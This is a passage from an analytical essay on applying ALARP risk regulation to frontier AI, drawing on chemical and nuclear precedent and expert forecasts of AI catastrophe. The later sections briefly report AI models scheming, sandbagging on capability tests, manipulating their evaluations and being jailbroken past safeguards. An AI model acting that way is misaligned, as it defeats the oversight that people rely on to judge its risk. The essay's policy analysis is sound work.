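Operators also differ in bargaining power. A large company with its own specialists can defend a ratio of 3, while a company without them is more likely to follow the guidance line by line. Fingleton found that shortages of qualified staff had this effect. Two plants with the same risk may then have different protection because one had better engineers to argue its case. A published factor would reduce that advantage, though better engineers would still influence the estimates more.

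### Seven teams and one ammonia store

The case for judgment is stronger if experts who assess the same plant reach similar conclusions. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes an EU-funded test of this. Seven teams from six countries, including one from HSE, analysed the same ammonia store. They had the same documents, visited the site together and agreed some common assumptions. Six estimated probabilities, while the seventh counted the barriers that would have to fail for an accident to happen.

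| Estimate | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance that a truck's loading arm breaks or disconnects | 1 in 6.7 million | 1 in 480 |
| Yearly chance that the refrigerated tank ruptures | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Distance at which gas from a ruptured pressurised tank could kill | 570 m | 3,800 m |
| Average distance at which the yearly risk of death falls to 1 in a million | 820 m | 1,676 m |

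If a measure to prevent the loading-arm accident had a ratio of 3 on the highest estimate, it would have a ratio of 42,000 on the lowest. The choice of team could also decide which tolerability band a house was in. Five teams produced comparable figures for the last row. Going by those average distances, two teams would put the risk at a house 1,200 metres away above HSE's broadly acceptable limit, and three would put it below.

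The teams agreed much better on the order of the risks. All six that used probabilities picked the same accident as the least likely, and nearly all agreed on the most likely. They also agreed that the site exceeded a limit on societal risk, though the organisers had deliberately placed an unrealistically dense population nearby. At a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year, the limit allowed an accident affecting 10 people, and the teams' estimates ranged from 20 to 2,000. So the teams agreed about a site that was well over the limit, and they could have told an operator which risks to tackle first. But ALARP also requires the operator to know when to stop reducing risk, which depends on the size of the risk.

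The project tested estimates of risk, not judgments about whether a safety measure was reasonably practicable. Inspectors might agree with each other more than these teams did, because they can rely on good practice, or they might agree less, because they also have to judge cost and disproportion.

Some of the spread came from choices a regulator could standardise. The teams assumed lengths from 10 to 1,000 metres for the same pipeline. Some ignored the time a pipe stood idle, and others took different failure rates from the same source. Common conventions would bring such estimates closer together, but the estimates could all still be wrong.

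### When discretion gives consistent results

Shared good practice does the most to make decisions consistent, because it removes the need to estimate a ratio. It depends on having many similar plants and on someone distinguishing the accepted standard from the best that any company has achieved.

Experienced inspectors can judge when a standard fits and when a plant is different enough to need something else. The ammonia project shows that expertise alone does not produce agreement, so inspectors also need to know what their colleagues decided in similar cases. That is difficult on nuclear projects, which can continue after the people who started them have left. The *Ways of Working* principles warn that changes of staff can lead to conflicting decisions.

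Inspectors also need feedback from accidents. According to HSE, about 1,500 workers a year suffer major but non-fatal injuries from moving machinery, which is enough to show whether a type of guard works. An inspector who asks for too little or too much protection against a reactor accident will probably never find out. Near misses and minor faults provide some information, but their causes may differ from those of disasters, as Miller's point about leaks suggests.

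Finally, courts have to review enough decisions for their judgments to guide later ones. They have done this for ordinary workplaces since *Edwards*, though not always consistently. At nuclear sites, where operators rarely challenge the regulator and appeals are a last resort, an inspector's view of what counts as gross disproportion can shape a plant for decades without a judge considering it.

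## Proposals to apply ALARP to frontier AI and the inputs they lack

Regulators of frontier AI have very little past practice to draw on, while nuclear inspectors have decades of it. People can use the same general-purpose model to write software, design a drug or plan an attack. Safety researchers worry most about cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, help with making biological and chemical weapons, and loss of human control over the systems. Several writers have considered whether ALARP could determine how much a developer must do to prevent such harms.

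### Proposals for a reasonableness test

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the EU AI Act told providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in law enforcement, to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) objected in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* that a provider can always add one more precaution. The Commission had already insisted on the same phrase for medical devices and refused to read it as ALARP. Certification bodies complained that it was no longer clear when to stop reducing risk, and some consultants advised manufacturers to move their cost-benefit analysis into a separate document.

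Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred a test of reasonableness borrowed from negligence law, which weighs the likelihood and severity of harm against the cost of a precaution and its effect on the usefulness of the activity. They offered ALARP as a possible compromise and a remedy for indeterminacy, although critics say ALARP is itself indeterminate. ALARP does give a provider a reason to stop reducing risk at some point, because the provider may consider cost, but the provider still has to work out where to stop.

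They also thought ALARP suited AI's unlikely but grave risks, because the disproportion factor rises with the risk. But HSE ties its rules of thumb to individual risk, which can be tiny even when a hazard threatens everyone. If a model had a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing 1% of humanity, each person's yearly risk would be 1 in 100 million, far below HSE's broadly acceptable limit, although the expected toll would be about 80 deaths a year.

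The final Act did not adopt ALARP. It requires that the remaining risk of a high-risk system be "judged to be acceptable" (quoted in Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*). For the most capable general-purpose models, it requires measures proportionate to the risk. Assessors could disagree about what is acceptable or proportionate as easily as they could about what counts as "gross" disproportion under ALARP.

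Koessler and colleagues want companies to set risk thresholds, which are limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they will accept. They describe one option in which companies set two limits and require risks between them to be ALARP, as HSE does. They acknowledge the complaint that ALARP is vague but do not try to answer it. Because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable, they would use risk thresholds mainly to help choose capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs more safeguards.

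For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts about the ALARP idea in autumn 2024. About 70% of the 166 participants answered that section. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), their answers averaged 0.90 for requiring safeguards between the upper and lower limits unless the cost was grossly disproportionate. The average was 1.25 for having an upper limit, but 0.00 on whether exceeding a risk threshold should trigger a strict rule, such as a ban on deployment. Under ALARP the upper limit is a strict rule, so support for the whole scheme is probably lower than 0.90. Schuett and colleagues concede that their questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable.

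*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes ALARP as an established method in other industries and does not recommend for or against it. However, it describes cost-benefit analysis as poorly suited to decisions this uncertain, which is a problem for anyone who expects to calculate a disproportion ratio.

### What developers use instead

Developers mostly rely on capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two: "High" models could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" models could open unprecedented ones. A model that reaches the High level must have safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concentrates on three areas, including biological and chemical capabilities.

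Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has moved away from a fixed limit on risk. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's first policy listed the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable and committed the company to pausing if it could not provide them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still promised to keep risks "below acceptable levels". The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

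One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help someone with a basic science degree make a catastrophic biological or chemical weapon. At that level, Anthropic plans to keep filters that block dangerous requests and to pay outsiders who find ways around them. It recommends that every developer make "a strong argument" that such attacks will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment and mitigation, and would like third parties to decide whether an argument is adequate.

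The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) asks developers to apply criteria for accepting risk, with a safety margin. Developers may state the risk as a number, a matrix or a word such as "moderate". Ziosi and colleagues say the margin should cover improvements in a model after testing, tests that fail to reveal its full abilities, and safeguards that people get around, but they find that developers' own frameworks often leave the margin out.

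A developer can use a capability threshold to decide when to add safeguards. ALARP is meant for deciding when the developer has added enough, which is harder.

### The baseline for marginal risk

Many developers also assess marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that the baseline may be human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. Koessler and colleagues think marginal risk usually suits dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, but not new ones, such as AI systems escaping control.

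The choice can decide whether a safeguard is worth its cost. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models, and attackers who use them to make biological weapons are expected to cause 8 deaths a year. If one company installs a safeguard, most attackers switch to the other model and expected deaths fall only to 7.5. If both install it, expected deaths fall to 2. If only one of the models existed, the safeguard would also reduce expected deaths from 8 to 2. The safeguard costs each company £48 million a year, and the value of preventing a fatality (VPF) is £2 million.

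| What the assessor judges | Deaths averted a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One safeguard, ignoring the other model | 6 | 4 |
| One safeguard, with the other model unprotected | 0.5 | 48 |
| One safeguard, with the other model already protected | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| Both safeguards together | 6 | 8 |

With a disproportion factor of 10, each company can refuse to add its safeguard as long as the other does nothing, even though the two safeguards together pass the test. This is the package problem with two duty-holders. Chemical companies rarely face it, because a leak at the plant next door does not reduce the number of lives their own valves save.

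On these figures, a company acting alone achieves very little. Anthropic gives a similar reason for dropping its earlier promise. It says that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it adds that this has not happened yet. The argument is plausible, but every developer can use it, and Koessler and colleagues warn that each might then behave recklessly because it expects the others to. A regulator with authority over both companies could avoid this by judging their safeguards together.

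A company that takes its own previous model as the baseline has a weaker excuse, since it can withdraw that model. Suppose the old model alone would lead to 6 of the 8 deaths. The company counts only the other 2 against its new model, and if the safeguard prevents 1.5 of them, the ratio is 16. If the company accepts 2 more expected deaths with each release, ten releases will add 20, although it never had to justify more than 2 at once. Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports, and the blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that these reports should cover models that pose a risk in absolute terms but add little to the risk others already pose. Covering those models would at least make the accumulated risk visible.

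### Inputs that a regulator could choose

A regulator would need a limit for intolerable risk. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, looked for one in other industries. Its paper *Responsible Scaling*, a critique of Anthropic's original policy, suggests a maximum yearly probability of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 billion for events that kill 1,000 people or more. Broadly acceptable levels are generally about 100 times lower. A model with a 1 in 2 million yearly chance of causing such an event would be broadly acceptable under the loosest maximum but 5,000 times over the strictest.

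Existing regulators disagree almost as widely. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report that a British limit for transporting dangerous substances is 1 in 10,000 a year, while a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels is 1 in a billion. HSE's societal limit, extended to 1,000 deaths in the two ways described earlier, becomes 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 2 million. IAPS's range is therefore wide more because policies differ than because of ignorance about AI, and a government could choose a figure from it. The government would also have to specify whether the limit applies to a model, a company or the whole industry, because ten companies that each reach a limit of 1 in 10,000 create a combined risk of about 1 in 1,000.

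OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* records a similar argument at an expert workshop. Some participants doubted that AI could have limits like those in aviation and nuclear power, because the technology is new, changes constantly and has many uses. Others answered that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing limits for it. That is a good reason to think a limit can be chosen, but it does not help show that a model is within it. Experts in the 2025 survey strongly opposed letting companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and favoured panels that include governments, companies, researchers and affected people (1.08).

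The disproportion factor is easier to supply. None of these proposals gives one for AI, but a regulator could adopt HSE's factor of 10 for high risks, or any other number, without learning more about the technology.

Very large harms are more difficult to value. If an event that would kill 1,000 people has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, the expected loss is 0.1 deaths a year, or £200,000. Even with a factor of 10, a developer would have to spend at most £2 million a year to prevent it. If the event would kill a billion people, the same calculation gives £2 trillion a year. Both events fall into IAPS's category of 1,000 deaths or more. Survey answers about small road risks are a poor guide to how to value a billion deaths. Anthropic's policy also covers the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", which has no accepted price. A government could adopt a figure anyway,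 as HSE did when it doubled the VPF for cancer, and developers would then at least use the same one.

### Whose costs count as the sacrifice

For an AI developer, the largest sacrifice may be time. Suppose a safeguard would avert 20 expected deaths, a benefit valued at £40 million, but delay a model by three months. The developer would lose £500 million in sales, of which £450 million would go to a competitor. If the assessor counts the developer's whole loss, the ratio of sacrifice to benefit is 12.5. If the assessor excludes the sales that go to the competitor, the ratio is 1.25. Adding £200 million for the benefits users miss during the delay raises this second ratio to about 6.3. If the developer can refuse a safeguard only when the ratio exceeds 10, only the first calculation permits refusal.

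Fraser and Bello y Villarino would count lost usefulness to the public against a safety measure, and compare it to the speed and convenience that drivers give up under a speed limit. A filter that blocks too much causes such a loss when, for example, it blocks a vaccine researcher's request. This usefulness is hard to measure. Maritime regulators have used company revenue as a proxy for an industry's benefits, but Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue may not reflect a fundamental scientific advance.

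Competitive position is the most contentious item. Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite Google's 2023 announcement that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepted, which they attribute to fear of losing out to OpenAI. If losing customers to a competitor counts as a sacrifice, a company could defend that decision under ALARP, and its defence would get stronger as competition increased. A regulator could exclude such losses by rule, much as HSE refuses to accept a lack of money as an excuse. Anthropic's claim that delay by a careful company makes the world less safe would be harder to exclude, because it concerns deaths as well as profits. Somebody would have to estimate how many extra deaths the competitor's weaker protections would cause during the delay. If the estimate were 5, the safeguard's benefit would fall from 20 deaths averted to 15.

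### Inputs that need evidence

Relevant good practice settles most British cases before anyone calculates a ratio. Many AI developers share practices, such as setting thresholds for the same dangers and testing models by trying to make them misbehave. But the surveyed experts agreed that it is still unclear which safeguards are adequate for which capabilities (1.13). A regulator could make developers' decisions more consistent by approving a list of safeguards. HSE, however, can check its list of machine guards against injury records. Without similar evidence, the accepted standard for AI might simply be whatever the largest companies do, which is what Fraser and Bello y Villarino feared from the Act's references to the "state of the art".

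The available evidence on safeguards is discouraging. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on recent models from seven companies. They also report that determined users can often recover dangerous knowledge that developers have trained a model to suppress. A safeguard that stops 90% of attempts may not stop 90% of attackers, because attackers can try again. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

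Developers respond by layering several safeguards. If three filters each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, only 1 attack in 1,000 gets through, but if the same attacks defeat all three, 1 in 10 gets through and the second and third filters add nothing. The disproportion ratios of those two filters could therefore be low or infinite, and testing each filter separately would not reveal which. Testing them together would help, although the answer could change as attackers learn.

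Knowledge of the risks is improving faster for cyberattacks than for loss of control. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method that breaks an attack into steps, estimates how likely each step is to succeed without AI, and then uses test results to estimate how much a model helps. Researchers have applied it to nine kinds of cyber risk, where they can draw on a long record of attacks. Loss of control has no relevant history, and the test results are open to doubt in a way that an engineer's tests of a valve are not, because Anthropic expects that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing.

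## Whether disagreement about AI catastrophe makes the test undecidable

Loss of control has no accident record, so people who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe rely mostly on judgment, and their estimates differ widely.

### Published estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) and the public in May and June 2026. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of all people within five years. The median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and at 1% and 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

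Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025 and let them see each other's anonymous reasons. Assuming no extra safeguards, the experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. But "catastrophic" meant either more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion, so an expert who expected a cyberattack to cause that much loss but no deaths could still give a high probability.

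Other surveys set no date. In 2023 the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of human extinction or something similar, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that four wordings of the question produced similar answers. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard debate on the subject gave a much higher median answer before the event, between 40% and 60%, probably in part because worried people chose to attend. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% in March 2026, and an updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) attributes about 3 percentage points of that to AI.

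Individual estimates differ even more. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99.99%, while the AI scientist Yann LeCun thinks one is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) reports that Anthropic's head of alignment science puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the chance of extinction within three years at 70% if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. By contrast, the median superforecaster in a 2022 tournament gave AI a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction by 2030.

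An ALARP calculation needs a yearly chance. If the risk is the same every year, a chance P over n years converts as follows:

**Yearly chance = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)**

| Who | Event | Estimate | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster, 2022 | Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 1 in 8 million |
| Median expert, slow AI progress | Over 10% of people die by 2030 | 0.08% | 1 in 5,600 |
| Metaculus users | Extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | 3% | 1 in 2,500 |
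| Median expert, rapid AI progress | Over 10% of people die by 2030 | 1% | 1 in 450 |
| Anthropic's head of alignment science | Everyone dies within a decade | Over 10% | Over 1 in 95 |
| Experts in the late 2025 study (mean) | A million deaths, $100 billion or equivalent harm by 2030 | 21.5% | 1 in 21 |
| Williams | Extinction within three years, without regulation | 70% | 1 in 3 |

The table exaggerates the disagreement because its rows describe different events. Anyone who puts the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity at 1 in 5,600 must put the chance that it kills at least a million people at least as high. The figure of 1 in 21 is probably too high for deaths alone. The calculations below use an event that kills at least a million people and a yearly chance between 1 in a million and 1 in 100. That range is narrower than the table's, but its highest value is still ten thousand times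 its lowest.

### Why the estimates differ

In 2023, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks studying and discussing each other's arguments. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's median was still about 170 times the sceptics'. When the organisers asked instead about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 32% and 1%, so changing the definition reduced the ratio more than the discussion did.

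The two sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so their disagreement was not simply a misunderstanding. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. Together they looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030, but the best one would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between their views.

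*Why They Disagree* (2025) analyses arguments from a podcast and similarly concludes that people disagree about forecasts and causes more than about morals. This matters for ALARP because a government can choose a disproportion factor or a VPF but not how AI will behave.

Another explanation is that some experts are unfamiliar with the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts know little about the main ideas in AI safety, and that the least familiar are also the least worried. Familiarity may cause concern, or worried people may read more. Either way, unfamiliarity cannot explain the views of the 2023 sceptics, who spent a median of 80 hours on the project and barely changed their minds.

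Estimates for smaller disasters differ much less. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. These imply yearly chances from about 1 in 57 to 1 in 21, less than a threefold difference. For a safeguard against such an event, the choice of a disproportion factor between 1 and 10 could matter more than the choice of forecaster.

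### Break-even probabilities

Suppose a safeguard costs £100 million a year and cuts by 10% the yearly chance, p, of an event that kills a million people. At a VPF of £2 million:

**Disproportion ratio = £100 million ÷ (0.1 × p × 1,000,000 × £2 million) = 0.0005 ÷ p**

| Yearly chance (p) | Expected deaths averted a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.1 | 500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 5 |
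| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 0.05 |

The break-even probability is the value of p at which the ratio equals the disproportion factor. It is 1 in 20,000 with a factor of 10 and 1 in 2,000 with a factor of 1. British lawyers and regulators have argued for decades over which factor to use, but that choice changes the break-even probability only tenfold, while the estimates of p differ ten-thousandfold. With either factor, some estimates are above the break-even probability and others are below it, so the test does not determine whether the safeguard is required.

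The test can be decidable when a safeguard is much cheaper. Suppose the developer could also cut p by 10% by paying someone £100,000 a year to review the most dangerous requests. Even at a p of 1 in a million, the ratio of cost to benefit is 0.5, so a sceptic and a pessimist would agree that the developer must hire the reviewer under any factor from 1 to 10. If a safeguard with the same effect cost £30 billion a year, the ratio would be 15 even at a p of 1 in 100, and the developer could refuse it.

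With a factor of 10, the test is undecidable for a safeguard that cuts p by 10% and costs between £2 million and £20 billion a year. That range probably includes most of the safeguards a large developer would want to argue about. Common sense would usually settle cases outside that range without a calculation.

The published estimates also cover all AI, whereas a duty-holder is responsible for its own models, and none of these surveys asks how much of the risk comes from one company. At a p of 1 in 5,600, a £100 million safeguard that protects against the whole risk has a ratio of 2.8. If ten developers each contribute a tenth of that risk and the safeguard affects only one of them, the ratio is 28. With a factor of 10, the developer must install the safeguard in the first case but not in the second.

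### Doubt about the 10%

The developer may be as unsure about the safeguard as about the danger. If the £100 million safeguard might cut p by anything from 1% to 30%, its ratio of cost to benefit at 1 in 10,000 is between 50 and 1.7. Over the whole range of p, the highest possible ratio is 300,000 times the lowest. Even the case for the reviewer becomes less clear, because if the reviewer cuts p by only 1%, the ratio at 1 in a million is 5. A developer could then reject the reviewer if the disproportion factor is 2 but not if it is 10.

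There is little evidence on how much safety measures would reduce the chance of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to imagine "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce AI risks. Their mean estimate of the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%. But the researchers did not specify the measures, and they acknowledge that experts may have had different policies in mind. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, mention work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. The chance of catastrophe might fall much less than scheming did if the remaining cases are the ones that models hide best.

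People's views on the danger may also be connected to how well they expect the safeguard to work. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, expect honest estimates to show a high risk and unreliable safeguards. Suppose a pessimist puts p at 1 in 100 but thinks the £100 million safeguard would cut it by only 0.1%, while an optimist puts p at 1 in 10,000 and expects a cut of 10%. Both get a ratio of 5, so they agree about whether to buy the safeguard even though their estimates of the danger differ a hundredfold. A survey of p alone cannot reveal this agreement.

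### Infinite harm

A larger death toll leaves fewer safeguards undecidable, because more of them become compulsory across the whole range of probabilities. If the event would kill 800 million people, about a tenth of humanity, the £100 million safeguard has a ratio of only 0.6 even at a p of 1 in a million, so the developer would have to install it at every probability in the range.

Feakins and colleagues, who want AI developers to learn from older safety-critical industries, write that if deploying a model carried even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe, the severity "would appear to be infinite". They think ALARP eases this problem because a company may deploy the model once the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

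If the harm is infinite, any safeguard that makes it even slightly less likely has an infinite benefit, so its ratio of cost to benefit is zero at any finite cost. The developer must then adopt every such safeguard, including never releasing the model. Because these safeguards all have the same ratio, the developer cannot use it to decide which to adopt first.

Capping the harm restores a finite answer, but the choice of cap then determines whether a safeguard is required. With a factor of 10, the break-even probability for the £100 million safeguard is 1 in 20,000 if the assessor counts a million deaths and 1 in 160 million if they count 8 billion. Counting people who would never be born lowers the break-even probability further. Weitzman's climate model depended on a cap in much the same way, and ALARP does not specify one.

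A more charitable reading is that Feakins and colleagues are describing a procedure and do not intend anyone to multiply by infinity. The developer removes a hazard if it can, reduces what is left, records each step and accepts the remaining risk. In their example, a developer cannot remove everything relevant to weapons from the training data, so it uses human feedback to train the model and then trains it further to block the harmful requests that still get through. The developer compares the effort each step would take with the improvement it would bring. It can decline a step that would bring no identifiable improvement, however terrible the catastrophe.

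This is a fair account of how safety engineers work, and it prevents a single entry marked "infinite" from ruling out every model. It does not help when a step brings a small but real improvement, because the developer still has to decide what that improvement is worth. It also leaves out the upper tolerability limit, above which cost normally does not excuse a risk. A government might well refuse to tolerate any appreciable chance of extinction.

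### What refusing a safeguard implies

Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in versions dated from December 2023 to March 2025. They found that no framework stated how much remaining risk the company would accept or how it would estimate probabilities. The companies listed the dangers they could foresee and planned for those. The reviewers argue that a company that continues on that basis assumes everything missing from its list is unlikely or harmless. Anthropic, for example, promised to make a compelling case that the threats it had not examined posed no substantial risk, but it made no commitments about highly persuasive models because it did not yet understand them well enough.

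A developer that refuses the £100 million safeguard, while accepting a factor of 10 and the other figures, implies that p is below the break-even probability of 1 in 20,000. If its head of alignment science believes that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade, that is about 1% a year, or 200 times the break-even probability. The developer would have to explain why it disagreed with that estimate, or show that its own models contributed very little of the danger.

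Collman and colleagues want companies to publish their estimates of total risk, the reliability of their safeguards and the risk they are willing to accept, even if the numbers are guesses. Many people would distrust such numbers. Shendruk complains that a figure like 10% sounds scientific but has no data behind it. Scribner reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who gives 10% to 20% himself, told CNN that anyone who makes such an estimate is "really just making a wild guess".

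They are right about the evidence, but if a developer published its guess, an inspector could at least see what a refusal depends on. The developer could still choose a convenient guess. It could announce a p of 1 in 50,000, calculate a ratio of 25 and refuse the safeguard, and nobody could prove the guess wrong. The reviewers' criticisms of particular wording may be out of date, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both revised their frameworks.

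### Deciding without an agreed probability

HSE's precautionary step would settle most of the undecidable cases in favour of the safeguard, because there is a plausible account of how AI could cause mass deaths and nobody can confidently show that the £100 million cost is disproportionate. But the same reasoning would apply to a safeguard costing £10 billion a year. The reasoning also holds only if the safeguard does no comparable harm, which a developer worried about less careful competitors would dispute.

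People can agree on precautions without agreeing on a probability. One sceptic in the 2023 project thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy as a 25% chance. Both are far above the probability at which most safeguards break even. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Someone who puts the chance at 1 in a million could still reasonably object to the expense of such precautions.

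Developers can compare safeguards by the cost of each unit of risk removed without estimating p. If one safeguard costs £100 million and cuts p by 10%, while another costs £30 million and cuts it by 5%, the second is cheaper per unit of risk removed whatever the value of p. This works only if both safeguards reduce the same danger and the developer knows by how much. The developer also needs a budget, because the ranking does not determine how much to spend.

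Ranking the dangers of AI is harder than ranking accidents at the ammonia store, where most of the teams agreed on which were most and least likely. In the late 2025 study, the five AI risks rated most severe had mean scores between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale. When the experts chose their three greatest concerns, only 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice. A developer could therefore defend several different rankings of these risks.

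Fixed limits would be easier to enforce if they applied to something other than probability. A maximum yearly chance of catastrophe of 1 in 10,000 lies in the middle of the disputed range, so inspectors would disagree about which models complied. A limit on capability avoids this problem because inspectors can check it with a pass-or-fail test. Collman and colleagues object that a test shows only the minimum a model can do, and that a capable model might deliberately do badly. Feakins and colleagues object to turning safety arguments into rigid standards because they want each argument to fit its context. Whoever sets the limit also needs some idea of how dangerous the capability is.

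A regulator could instead adopt a pooled forecast as its official p, much as appraisers use an official VPF. In support of pooling, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* analyses 38 resolved questions from the 2022 tournament and finds that the median forecast was substantially more accurate than a typical individual's. But pooling does not remove errors that most forecasters share. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Accuracy on the resolved questions was also unrelated to people's views on long-term risk, so a regulator cannot use it to decide whom to ask about catastrophe.

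The regulator would also have to choose how to pool the forecasts. Suppose five forecasters give yearly chances of 1 in a million, 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The £100 million safeguard has a cost-to-benefit ratio of 5 at the median, 1 in 10,000, and 0.2 at the mean, about 1 in 450. With a disproportion factor of 2, the developer can refuse the safeguard if the regulator uses the median, but not if it uses the mean. An official p would make decisions consistent, but critics could fairly say the government had made up a number.

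If good practice existed for frontier AI, it would remove the need for a numerical estimate in many cases. Feakins and colleagues point out that frontier AI lacks the regulations and industry standards that engineers in other fields use to derive detailed safety requirements. Ziosi and colleagues warn that some emerging AI practices may undermine established risk management, so copying the leading companies could spread their mistakes.

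A regulator could still borrow procedures from other industries. Feakins and colleagues observe that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not simply because it passes its tests. They complain that research on AI safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, concentrates on release. An inspector could require a developer to keep a log of hazards from the start of training and record what it did about each one. The inspector could check the log without an agreed p, but the log would not show whether the developer had spent enough.

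### Whether inspectors could rely on judgment

Discretion works best with many similar cases, a record of colleagues' decisions, feedback from accidents and regular review by courts. Frontier AI has only a few developers, and each new model may differ from the last in ways that matter. Courts have had little chance to rule on how much a developer must spend to prevent a catastrophe.

Governments are beginning to build a record of decisions. In June 2026 the US government used its export controls to suspend foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, which closed two days earlier, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Such decisions could guide later ones if governments published their reasons.

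Inspectors can get feedback on some harms. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, about twice the 2022 figure. The median expert predicts losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion, only about 50% more, if it is rapid. An inspector who asked for too little protection against AI-assisted fraud would have some chance of seeing the mistake in the next few years' figures.

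Inspectors who judged the chance of an event that kills a million people would learn very little from experience. If the true yearly chance were 1 in 100, there would still be an 82% chance of 20 years passing without such an event. If it were 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million, 20 years without one would be almost certain, so that record would not help inspectors tell which was true.
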